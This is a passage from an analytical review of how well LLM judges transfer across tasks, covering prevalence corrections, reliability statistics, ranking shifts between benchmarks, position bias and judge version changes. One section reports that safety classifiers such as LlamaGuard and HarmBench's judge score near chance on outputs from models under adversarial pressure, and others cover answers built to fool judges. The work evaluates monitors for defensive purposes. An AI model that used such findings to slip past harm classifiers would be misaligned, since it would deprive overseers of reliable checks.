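*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* argues that developers have barely adapted their judges, or their tests of judges, to different tasks and domains. It is a position paper based on a selective reading of well-known work, so it can't show how common these faults are.

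### What can change between two tasks

The table describes the five changes that matter most, using the example of a team that tested its judge on chatbot answers and now wants to use it on tender summaries.

| What changes | Example | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| The construct | From which answer people prefer to whether a summary is correct | The meaning of the verdict |
| The share of good outputs | From half to one in ten | Kappa, and how far to trust a "pass" |
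| The kinds of error | From an answer about the wrong subject to "over" in place of "in each of" | Specificity |
| The systems judged | From older chatbots to a newer model that writes more persuasively | Sensitivity and specificity |
| The experts who set the standard | From graduate students to procurement lawyers | The labels, and so every measure based on them |

A change in the share of good outputs is the easiest to deal with, because simple arithmetic can correct for it. The hardest is a change in what the labels measure, since if the earlier labels recorded preferences, for example, no formula can convert the judge's agreement with them into the rate at which it detects legal errors.

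Changing the experts can also change the results, even if the texts and the judge stay the same. Suppose the graduate students would have passed a summary that left out the deposit, but a lawyer would fail it. A judge that passes the summary is right by the students' standard and wrong by the lawyer's.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. The table shows its results on three batches of 1,000 outputs. In the last batch, the errors are subtler, and specificity drops to 0.60.

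| | Half good | 10% good | 10% good, subtler errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs passed | 450 of 500 | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Bad outputs passed | 50 of 500 | 90 of 900 | 360 of 900 |
| Pass rate | 50% | 18% | 45% |
| Share of passed outputs that are bad | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% | 63% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.20 |

The judge's error rates and raw agreement are the same in both batches, but a "pass" is right 90% of the time in the first batch and only 50% of the time in the second. If an office relied on the 90% agreement and treated passed summaries as safe, half the summaries it published from the second batch would be bad.

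If the office only wants to know how many of the summaries are good, it can correct the pass rate. Epidemiologists have long used the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. With pass rate $p$, sensitivity $q_1$ and specificity $q_0$, the estimated share of good outputs is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For the second batch, this gives (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10, which is correct. The correction works even though the office measured the error rates on a batch with five times as many good outputs.

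For the third batch, the old rates give (0.45 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80, or about 44% good, while the new rates give the correct figure, (0.45 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.50 = 10%. With the old rates, the office would believe it had more than four times as many good summaries as it did. It couldn't detect the error from the verdicts alone, because a judge with the old error rates would also pass 45% of a batch that was 44% good. The office can only tell the two cases apart by labeling some of the new summaries.

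### When the error rates hold and when they move

Lee and colleagues recommend this correction partly because it still works when the share of good outputs changes. In a simulation, they kept the judge's sensitivity and specificity fixed and varied the share of correct answers in the labelled set from 25% to 75%, while keeping it at 50% in the set they wanted to measure. The corrected estimate remained unbiased.

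Other corrections became biased because they carry over a less stable quantity. One method reuses the share of outputs passed by the judge that were good. In the example above, that share falls from 90% to 50% between the first two batches, although the judge is no worse.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirms the standard correction's advantage, even though the paper proposes a rival method. When the share of good outputs differed between the labelled and unlabelled sets, the standard correction's average bias stayed below 0.007, while the rival method was off by 0.14 at the extremes. The rival method was considerably more precise when the shares matched.

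Both results assume that the judge's error rate on good outputs is the same in both sets, and that its error rate on bad outputs is too. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that evaluators usually run the same judge with the same prompt on both sets. But the error rates can still change if the texts differ.

A case study in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows how much can go wrong when only the system being judged changes. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the same biology questions from MMLU-Pro, and the judge Mistral Large marked the answers right or wrong. The study summarises the judge's quality as

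$$J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$$

which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with correctness. On Qwen's answers, $J$ was 0.38. On Gemma's, it was 0.09, barely distinguishable from guessing. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, showed a similar gap, at 0.53 and 0.18.

Gemma 3 was in fact the more accurate model, by 4.8 percentage points. Mistral's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates made matters worse and put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of about 19 to 49 points. The formula explains why. When both models get the same error rates, most of the terms cancel, leaving

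$$\hat{\theta}_A - \hat{\theta}_B = \frac{p_A - p_B}{J}$$

A shared correction divides the gap between the models by a number between 0 and 1, which enlarges the gap but can't change its direction. It therefore can't fix a comparison that the raw verdicts got backwards. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but with such a weak judge the interval became too wide to be useful.

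In mathematics, the judges' quality did not clearly differ between the two models. With Mistral as the judge, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, although the models were almost exactly level. Reusing error rates can therefore be unsafe when the systems are close, even if a check finds no clear difference in those rates.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied a judge's error rates to a kind of data on which they had not been measured. The judge decided whether points from different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. The study measured its sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) on a labelled set that contained no pairs of two human reviewers, then used those rates for such pairs as well. It calls this "a plausible but untested assumption". The assumption may well hold, but AI reviewers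 probably phrase their points more uniformly than people do, which could make similar pairs easier to recognise.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) reports that earlier studies of judges' stated confidence had not tested whether an adjustment that makes that confidence accurate on one task also works on another.

### A reliability figure can describe the answers

Some teams try to avoid the cost of labels by using statistics from exam design that can be computed from the judge's verdicts alone. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows why these statistics provide little information about the judge, even on the texts used to compute them.

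One of these statistics is KR-20, which measures whether the yes/no items in a test rank candidates consistently. For a checklist of $K$ items,

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

where $p_j$ is the share of answers that satisfy item $j$ and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores. The value is high when answers that satisfy one item tend to satisfy the others. Cronbach's alpha, which Feuer and colleagues used in their measure of psychometric validity, is the general form of the same statistic.

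Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims. He had put the claims into the answers himself, so he knew which ones each answer contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each claim was present. Its verdicts were readable for 180 of the answers, and 4.72% of those verdicts were wrong. The KR-20 reliability coefficient was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the true ones, so a judge that made no mistakes would have had almost the same coefficient.

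The match to two decimals is partly luck. If Haiku's mistakes had fallen at random, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470, but they clustered within certain answers and questions, which raised it back up. Mistakes can raise a reliability score, which is a good reason not to read it as a measure of accuracy.

In a simulation, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20, a reliability coefficient, ranged from 0.01 when the answers were all about equally good to 0.68 when they varied widely. Judges with error rates of 10% and 20% both got about 0.45 when the less accurate judge had the more varied answers. A team that measured 0.68 on a mixed batch of chatbot answers could therefore get a much lower value on summaries from a single good system, even if the judge was just as accurate.

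Two other statistics in the study can be mistaken for the probability of a correct pass or fail, and they have similar problems. The dependability index was between 0.54 and 0.68 for error-free verdicts. Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.75 to 0.85 for them, because it treats the ten claims as a sample from a longer possible checklist and counts the chance variation in that sample as error. Both statistics are reasonable for studying the checklist, but Zhu concludes that a team studying the judge needs true labels or has to vary the judge's instructions and see how much the verdicts change.

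Haiku accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Of its 85 mistakes, 46 came from three of the 13 questions with readable verdicts. With only 13 questions, the 95% interval for the false acceptance rate was wide, from 5.5% to 15.5%. Another set of science questions could therefore produce a noticeably different error rate, even with the same judge, prompt and kind of answer.

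Zhu tested one judge on artificial answers that repeated the checklist's sentences word for word. Such answers are easier to mark than real ones. The error rates won't generalise, but the argument about KR-20 doesn't depend on them.

### Safety judges on adversarial outputs

Safety researchers use judges to decide whether a model has produced harmful content. They typically validate these judges on a fixed set of outputs, often finding high agreement, and then apply them to outputs from models that someone is deliberately trying to make misbehave. This changes the models that wrote the outputs, the style of the outputs under adversarial pressure, and the category of harm, all at once. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines how these changes affect the judges' accuracy.

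The researchers collected 6,642 human labels on four open models' responses to 100 harmful requests and compared them with the verdicts of four specialised judges, including LlamaGuard-3 and the classifier from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, where guessing would score 50%, the judges' average accuracy was in the fifties. For requests of the same kind, the HarmBench judge's accuracy ranged from 45% on one model's outputs to 58% on another's.

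Changing the cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless" would not have solved the problem. A useful judge should usually score a randomly chosen harmful output higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On one model's outputs, one of the judges did this between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on how the outputs were produced. Adding more judges didn't reliably help either. On some requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and still disagreed with the human labels.

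The way the researchers chose outputs to label probably exaggerates the loss. To save money, they had people label only the outputs that another safety judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded most plain refusals, which are common and easy to recognise. One judge had already misclassified all the harmless outputs that remained, so it isn't surprising that other judges often did too. The results are a fair estimate of a judge's accuracy when it gives a second opinion on flagged outputs, but its accuracy over all outputs would almost certainly be higher.

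The definition of harm may have changed too. The labellers marked an output as harmful if the model at least partly complied with the request, even if the answer was wrong or wouldn't work. A judge built around a stricter definition would score lower because of that difference, and the study doesn't separate this from failures to recognise harm.

The paper also gives inconsistent counts of how many labelled outputs were harmful, though this matters less for the accuracy figures because they come from the balanced subset. All four judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are poor evidence about current models. They are better evidence that a judge can have high agreement on a fixed test set and still have very low accuracy on the hard cases it encounters in use.

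### The case for transfer

Most personnel psychologists once believed, contrary to the 1937 view, that a test's validity was specific to the situation, so every employer needed its own study. They concluded this because the correlation between scores on the ability tests used to select staff and later job performance varied a great deal between studies, even for what looked like the same test and the same job.

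In 1977, Schmidt and Hunter proposed that much of this variation was not real. Many studies were small, so their correlations would have differed by chance even if the true value were the same everywhere. Supervisors' ratings of performance were also unreliable, and employers could only observe the people they had hired. When those people's scores span a narrower range than all applicants' scores, the test looks less valid than it is (Sackett, 2021). KR-20, a measure of reliability, fell for the same reason in Zhu's simulation when the answers became more alike.

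Schmidt and Hunter's statistical model estimated how much variation such faults would produce by themselves. If little variation remained after subtracting that amount, an employer could rely on the earlier studies without running a new one. If a lot remained, the employer still needed a local study, and the model provided a better way to analyse it.

Suppose a judge's true specificity is 0.80 in every domain, and each domain's validation sample contains 50 bad outputs. About 95% of the measured specificities will fall between 0.69 and 0.91, so one team could report 0.72 and another 0.88 even though the judge's true specificity is the same in both domains. With only ten bad outputs per sample, the range widens to about 0.5 to 1.

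With results from enough domains, researchers can subtract the noise:

$$\text{real variance} \approx \text{observed variance} - \text{average of } \frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of bad outputs in each sample. If the measured specificities average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.07, the observed variance is 0.0049. Sampling alone accounts for 0.80 × 0.20 / 50 = 0.0032, or about two-thirds of it. The real standard deviation is then about 0.04, and a team entering a similar new domain could expect a specificity of roughly 0.72 to 0.88 before labelling anything.

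The argument also weakens the case for relying on a small local test. Schmidt et al. (1993) wrote that sampling error made it impossible to estimate validity accurately from small studies in a single setting, and that believers in situational specificity had not understood this. If the procurement office labels 40 summaries and finds only four bad ones, its estimate of the judge's specificity will be too imprecise to be much use. Good evidence from similar notices elsewhere could be more informative.

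The field largely accepted Schmidt and Hunter's view. According to the Association for Psychological Science's citation for Schmidt, *2007-2008 James McKeen Cattell Fellow Award*, this work led the field to reject the belief that validity is specific to the situation. An award citation is not a neutral source, though, and the result had limits from the start. Schmitt (1984) describes the earlier findings as showing that validity generalises "within broad occupational families". In his own analysis of published studies, much of the variation in validity remained after he corrected for sample size.

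Some of the differences between judged systems are also too large to be noise. In biology, the 95% interval for the difference in Mistral's $J$ between the two judged models ran from 0.13 to 0.46. In mathematics, the interval included zero, so chance could explain that difference.

The comparison with personnel tests has other limits. Schmidt and Hunter pooled studies of similar tests for similar jobs, and every study measured how well the test predicted job performance. A judge's agreement with people's preferences and its detection of legal errors are different constructs, so their average would have no clear meaning. An employment test can also stay the same for decades, while a judge changes whenever someone changes its model or prompt.

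Schmidt and Hunter's method could pool a result from the same judge and prompt on another city's tender summaries if procurement lawyers had labelled those summaries for correctness. The office would still have to check whether the same system wrote both cities' summaries and whether they contain the same sorts of mistake. The MT-Bench result should not be included, however many people had labelled the answers.

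## The same judges measured on different tasks

The most direct way to find out whether a validation result applies to another task is to measure the same judge on both. The level of agreement might stay the same, so that a judge with a kappa of 0.8 on one task has about 0.8 on the next. Or only the ranking might stay the same, so that the better of two judges remains better even when both do worse. A team can choose between judges if only the ranking holds, but it needs the level of agreement to decide whether to trust a judge's verdicts.

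### Eleven older models on twenty datasets

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) introduced JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets of human judgments with more than 70,000 items. They had 11 models make the same judgments and gave them the human annotators' instructions where these were available. JUDGE-BENCH is unrelated to *JudgeBench*, the set of hard pairs on which GPT-4o scored little better than guessing.

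The researchers computed kappa for labels and Spearman's correlation for scores on a scale. Spearman's correlation compares two orderings and is 1 when they match and 0 when they are unrelated. If several people had judged the same items, the researchers also estimated a human ceiling, which is how well a single annotator typically agrees with the group's pooled judgment. The table shows some results for GPT-4o, one of the best models in the study.

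| Dataset | What the judge assesses | Measure | GPT-4o | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, natural | Which output follows the instruction | Kappa | 0.84 | – |
| LLMBar, adversarial | The same, with wrong outputs built to fool judges | Kappa | 0.58 | – |
| QAGS | Whether a news summary is consistent with the facts | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Topical Chat | Two qualities of a reply in a conversation | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
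| DICES-990 | Whether a chatbot's reply is safe | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Recipe generation | Six qualities of a recipe | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| WMT 2020 | Quality of English–German translations | Spearman | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| WMT 2023 | Quality of English–German translations | Spearman | 0.22 | – |

GPT-4o almost reached the human ceiling on factual consistency and exceeded the estimated ceiling on recipes. On conversation replies, it agreed with people only slightly more than chance would predict, but the people hardly agreed with one another either. The ceiling there was still 0.58, at least partly because the pooled judgment includes each annotator's own labels. But difficulty for humans doesn't explain all of the variation. On a set of logic problems, the annotators agreed perfectly about whether a model's reasoning was sound, but GPT-4o's kappa was only 0.42. On DICES, the models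 tended to choose "unsafe" or "unsure" over "safe", so their agreement fell below chance.

Some low scores reflect refusals. On a set of medical questions, GPT-4o gave a usable answer only about 35% of the time, and the researchers filled the gaps with random labels. Its kappa there was 0.01, which is weak evidence of how well it would have judged the items it declined to assess.

The two translation datasets are the most useful comparison for anyone hoping to reuse a validation result. They cover the same languages and task type, but GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.63 on the 2020 texts to 0.22 on the 2023 texts for English–German, and from 0.54 to 0.17 for Chinese–English. Five of the six models with the most complete results lost at least 0.20 on English–German. The 2023 translations may have been closer in quality, which would lower the correlation even for an equally good judge. The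 raters and scales also differed, with professional translators scoring the 2020 texts from 0 to 6 and a mix of professionals and semi-professionals scoring the 2023 texts from 0 to 100. These explanations are hard to separate without a human ceiling for 2023.

The ranking of the models also changed between tasks. On NewsRoom, a set of news summaries, GPT-4o scored 0.59 and the open model Mixtral 8x22B scored 0.44. On SummEval, another set of news summaries, GPT-4o scored 0.35 and Mixtral 8x22B scored 0.54. About 13% of GPT-4o's SummEval answers were unusable and were replaced with random scores, but that is probably too few to explain the whole reversal. The smaller Mixtral 8x7B had the highest kappa of the six models at judging whether sentences are grammatical, with 0.55 against GPT-4o's 0.34.

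Results also depended on which quality the models judged. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did best on verbosity and on whether a reply was plausible in a conversation, while the two Mixtral models did best on coherence and consistency. All the models did poorly at judging how engaging a reply was.

On datasets with graded scores, every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. GPT-4o's correlations average about 0.65 over the three datasets with non-expert raters and 0.45 over the ten with expert raters. But the non-experts rated news summaries and conversational replies, while the experts rated translations, chains of reasoning and other dialogues, so the tasks may explain the gap. In one dataset, both groups labelled the same chatbot replies for safety, and GPT-4o's kappa was nearly the same with the experts (−0.20) as with the non-experts (−0.22).

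Every model also agreed with people more about human-written text than about machine-written text. Bavaresco and colleagues take this as a sign that models favour machine writing. Lower agreement alone can't show that, because a judge that was too harsh on machine writing would also disagree with people, and the datasets of human-written text used different questions. The result is still a warning, since most judges mainly evaluate machine-written text.

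These figures are now outdated as a guide to models. All 11 models date from 2024 or earlier, and the standard prompt told them to answer without explaining. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help. JUDGE-BENCH is still useful evidence that one average would describe any of these judges poorly. GPT-4o's mean kappa, for example, was 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.32 across datasets.

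### Three benchmarks and 21 newer judges

*Reliability without Validity* repeats the exercise with fewer tasks and much newer models. In March and April 2026, its researchers collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks, all of which ask for a choice between two answers:

- **MT-Bench** asks which answer people prefer. It supplied 2,391 human judgments.
- **JudgeBench** asks which answer is correct. Its 350 pairs cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The same model wrote both answers in a pair, so differences in house style give little away.
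- **RewardBench** asks the judge to pick the answer that the benchmark's makers marked as chosen over one they marked as rejected. The 2,981 pairs cover chat, reasoning and safety.

The table gives the rank and kappa of nine of the judges.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1st (0.511) | 2nd (0.841) | 1st (0.898) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2nd (0.489) | 1st (0.875) | 4th (0.879) |
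| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3rd (0.486) | 13th (0.545) | 12th (0.826) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5th (0.465) | 20th (0.283) | 17th (0.769) |
| GPT-5.4 | 7th (0.457) | 9th (0.606) | 5th (0.879) |
| GPT-4o | 8th (0.451) | 18th (0.309) | 18th (0.745) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15th (0.435) | 7th (0.653) | 6th (0.873) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17th (0.430) | 5th (0.715) | 10th (0.834) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18th (0.406) | 19th (0.289) | 21st (0.616) |

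Llama 3.3 70B falls 15 places from MT-Bench to JudgeBench, though the paper's abstract puts the largest shift at 14. Eleven of the 21 judges move by at least four places between at least one pair of benchmarks. The paper reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are in the top three on every benchmark, but Opus is fourth on RewardBench by the paper's own kappas, only 0.007 behind second place.

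### Partial transfer

Judge rankings partly transfer between MT-Bench and JudgeBench, so the conclusion in *Reliability without Validity* that they do not transfer is too strong. Spearman's correlation between the kappas on the two benchmarks is 0.50. If you pick two of the 21 judges at random, the one with the higher kappa on MT-Bench also has the higher kappa on JudgeBench 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 21 judges, the estimate is rough, and the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.8.

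Most of the agreement comes from the two ends of the table. Three of the top four judges on MT-Bench are also the top three on JudgeBench, and the bottom four on MT-Bench are all 16th or lower on JudgeBench. For the 13 judges in between, the correlation is −0.26. With so few judges, the negative value could easily be chance, and correlations usually shrink when the range of scores is narrower. Still, MT-Bench scores were not useful for choosing among these judges for a task that requires correct answers.

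MT-Bench barely separates the 13 judges, whose kappas all lie between 0.430 and 0.465. The sampling error of a single kappa on 2,391 comparisons is roughly 0.03 either way, and probably more because the comparisons share only 80 questions. On JudgeBench, the same judges range from 0.283 to 0.720.

JudgeBench and RewardBench order the judges much more similarly, with a correlation of 0.89. For two randomly chosen judges, the one that does better on one benchmark also does better on the other 86% of the time. MT-Bench and RewardBench correlate at 0.51. These correlations fit the argument from measurement theory that results transfer best between tasks that measure similar things, since many pairs of answers in RewardBench, like those in JudgeBench, include one with a definite fault. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the judges' kappas on MT-Bench fall in a narrow range, which would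 lower its correlation with any other benchmark.

Even when a judge holds the same rank on two benchmarks, its level of agreement can differ widely between them. GPT-4o is 18th on both JudgeBench and RewardBench, but its kappa is 0.31 on JudgeBench and 0.75 on RewardBench. If the procurement office's summaries contain errors as hard to spot as those in JudgeBench, a team that saw only the RewardBench result would wrongly conclude that it had a dependable judge.

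### Why the MT-Bench kappas are so low

On MT-Bench, raw agreement is between 79% and 85%, but no kappa is much above 0.5. The gap averages 38.6 percentage points. The paper calls this "kappa deflation" and emphasises that it affects all 21 judges. Some gap is inevitable, because the formula for kappa implies

$$p_o - \kappa = \frac{p_e\,(1 - p_o)}{1 - p_e}$$

which is positive whenever there is any chance agreement and the judge is less than perfect.

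The paper's explanation doesn't account for the size of the gap between raw agreement and kappa. It attributes the gap to three equally common labels (the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie), which would make chance agreement one third. With $p_o = 0.85$ and $p_e = 1/3$, kappa would be 0.775, only 7.5 points below raw agreement. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of about 0.71. The paper also gets the effect of balance backwards, since spreading labels evenly lowers chance agreement.

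The more likely cause is that the two numbers cover different pairs. The raw agreement figure leaves out every pair that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include those pairs. If people called a fifth of the pairs ties and divided the rest evenly between the two options, a judge that never declared a tie but matched 85% of their other choices would agree with them on 68% of all pairs. Chance agreement would be 40%, so kappa would be 0.47, close to what the study found.

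If that is right, the MT-Bench kappas depend heavily on how often a judge declares a tie when people do. Ranking the judges by raw agreement on both benchmarks removes much of this effect and raises the correlation between MT-Bench and JudgeBench to about 0.63, but Llama still drops from 7th to 19th. The instability in the published rankings is therefore partly real and partly a result of the scoring.

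JudgeBench may have a milder version of the same problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro has higher raw agreement than Opus 4.6 (96.4% against 95.6%) but a lower kappa. Gemini's kappa is 0.84, whereas 96.4% agreement should give about 0.93 when two labels are equally common. The raw figure probably omits some of Gemini's verdicts, and the ranking of the two judges depends on how one counts those verdicts.

### What newer models change

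The best judges are now much better than GPT-4o at recognising correct answers on *JudgeBench*. Kappa rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.88. The three OpenAI models scored 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with people's preferences, so testing on preferences alone would have missed almost all of their improvement.

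The improvement also makes transfer less of a problem for the strongest judges, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 do well on every task in the study. It is less clear that they would do well on other tasks, because the three benchmarks are public, English-language and mostly general in content. A score of 0.88 on JudgeBench doesn't show that a judge can evaluate answers about procurement law, for example.

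The study's settings probably understate how well some judges perform. To keep the comparison even, the researchers switched off or tightly limited the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2. Their listed settings show no such limit for MiniMax M2.7 or GPT-oss 120B. From MT-Bench to JudgeBench, MiniMax rose 12 places and GPT-oss rose 6, while DeepSeek fell 10. Reasoning should help more with finding a correct answer than with predicting a preference, so the unequal settings may have caused some of the rank changes. They can't have caused all of them, because Claude Haiku 4.5 ran without its optional reasoning mode and still rose 8 places.

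### Sensitivity to the order of the answers

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. To measure it, researchers show each pair in both orders. Every answer then comes first once, so a judge without this bias should choose the first position half the time. *Reliability without Validity* reports the distance from one half:

$$\text{position bias} = \left|\Pr(\text{first answer wins}) - 0.5\right|$$

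On MT-Bench, position bias was 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which means that one position won about 69% of the time, and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yet both judges were among the most repeatable, scoring 0.992 and 0.988 out of 1. Opus 4.6 had a bias of only 0.004, but other newer models did less well, with biases of 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.094 for DeepSeek V3.2.

A judge can have a low bias score and still be very sensitive to answer order. MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of 0.020 but changed its verdict on 18.1% of MT-Bench pairs when the answers swapped places. Some changes favoured the first position and others the second, so they cancelled out in the bias score. The share of changed verdicts, or flip rate, is therefore safer to check.

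Flip rates depend on the task. Averaged over the 17 judges with results on both benchmarks, the flip rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench. Llama's rose from 7.7% to 25.3% and GPT-4o-mini's from 12.7% to 38.0%, while the rates for Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from just under 4% to about 2%. A judge that is unsure which answer is right is more easily swayed by the order of the answers, which would explain why flip rates rose most for the weaker judges on the harder benchmark. The judges' flip rates on the two benchmarks have a rank correlation of 0.66, so judges that flipped less on one tended to flip less on the other.

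*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found even more stable rankings. It tested seven judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, on six benchmarks and gave credit for a pair only if the judge chose the right answer whichever answer came first. Rankings on this measure had an average correlation of 0.87 between benchmarks, and no two benchmarks had a correlation below 0.71. The paper calls the measure position robustness, but it also depends on accuracy, because a judge that is consistently wrong scores zero. The result is therefore also evidence that accuracy rankings can transfer between benchmarks.

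The two studies conflict. Six of the seven judges appear in both, and in *Reliability without Validity* the rank correlation between their kappas on MT-Bench and JudgeBench is −0.6. The studies use different prompts, samples and scoring rules, and neither paper shows which difference explains the conflict. The negative correlation could also be due to chance, since there are only six judges and their MT-Bench kappas span just 0.07. Any claim about whether rankings transfer should state the measure used to produce them.

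The scoring rule also changes a judge's measured accuracy. GPT-4o agreed with the labels on 66.7% of JudgeBench pairs when it judged each pair once, but on 51.1% when Li and colleagues required the right answer in both orders.

In the same study, all seven judges ranked in exactly the same order on JudgeBench and on JudgeBench-Pro, a harder version that adds features meant to bias the judge. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 86.8% to 71.4%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 66.4% to 15.6%. Haiku ranked fourth both times, yet a team could reasonably use it on the ordinary pairs but not on the adversarial ones.

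Estimates of judges' bias towards longer answers also depend on the test. In *Reliability without Validity*, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and 0.0004 for MiniMax M2.7. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* added harmless padding to answers and measured a bias of roughly 0.13 for the MiniMax judges, including M2.7. The two numbers are on different scales, but the first suggests that length hardly matters, while the second suggests that padding still changes some verdicts.

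### Different errors, different judges

The kinds of error often change with the task. Li and colleagues planted four kinds of error in otherwise correct answers and asked the judges to pick the better version. In a set of 139 difficult pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall. It chose correctly in 80.8% of the pairs with a factual error, but in only 36.7% of those where the flawed answer left out a necessary qualification. GPT-4o-mini did worst overall and chose correctly in 26.9% of the pairs with a factual error, but in 51.7% of those with an omission.

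The paper describes GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 56.7%, as the judges most sensitive to omissions. But guessing would score 50%, and there were only 30 omission pairs, so there is little evidence that either judge could detect omissions. There is stronger evidence that Sonnet's skill with factual errors didn't extend to missing qualifications. For the procurement office, this means a judge that reliably catches a wrong deadline could easily pass a summary that omits the deposit.

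Judges make different errors on longer outputs. In *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), researchers edited transcripts of multi-turn conversations. Some judges missed subtle violations that the researchers had inserted, while others penalised transcripts in which the researchers had corrected the problem. The paper concludes that a judge's results on single free-text answers do not generalise to the work of AI agents, which act over many steps.

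### When the judge gets a new version

Model providers replace their models every few months, so a team may have to decide whether its validation of one judge still holds for that judge's successor. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. It used two strong judges from other companies as references.

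| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (adversarial pairs) | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM (general pairs) | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena (people's preferences) | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict (technical support answers) | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

The smallest Qwen model would have looked acceptable to a team that tested it only on PandaLM, but it did no better than guessing on LLMBar. A model almost 19 times larger did much better on LLMBar but no better on PandaLM. The apparent decline on Judge's Verdict could be chance, since there were only 200 items.

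The researchers compared each model with the next one in its series on the three datasets of pairs, for a total of 18 comparisons. After they corrected for the number of tests, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters was a clear improvement, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. No MiniMax release differed from the previous one by more than 2.2 percentage points.

A team that had measured MiniMax M2.5 on one of these datasets would have had a good estimate of M2.7's accuracy on the same dataset, which is some evidence in favour of reusing a validation result. But two versions can be equally accurate and still give different verdicts. If a new version corrects 40 of the old one's mistakes and makes 40 new ones, its accuracy stays the same and the statistical test finds no difference, yet 80 verdicts have changed. M2.7 was also no steadier than M2.5. It changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts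 when the answers swapped places, the highest rate of the four MiniMax releases.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, looked at those individual changes. Three open models and their successors scored up to 300 research proposals in machine learning, with the same prompt and rubric each time. They describe the score that version $v$ gives to text $x$ as

$$s_v(x) = g_v\!\left(w_v^\top z(x) + b_v\right)$$

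Here $z(x)$ is how the judge assesses the text on each criterion, $w_v$ is the weight it gives to each one, $b_v$ is its general leniency, and $g_v$ turns the total into a score on the scale. The model is idealised, because nobody can observe the weights directly, but it separates changes that have different consequences. If only the leniency changes, all scores move together and a new pass mark can compensate. If the weights change, some texts change rank, and nobody can predict which from the old scores alone. If $g_v$ becomes flat, good and bad texts get the same score.

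| Change of version | Average score | Share of the top 30% replaced | Pairs of proposals with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient by 0.33 standard deviations | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Stricter by 0.11, possibly by chance | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | More lenient by 0.45 | 59% | 86% |

Some of this turnover is noise, because the judges' scores also varied when the same version ran twice. Beyond that noise, changing the version added 12 percentage points to the turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

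Gemma's average score hardly changed, but the new version scored weak proposals much lower and strong ones higher, so the average was a poor guide to how its judgments had changed. The change may well be an improvement. On a separate set of proposals with known quality, both Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones far better than their predecessors did. The old validation would have understated how well they do this and given the wrong list of accepted proposals.

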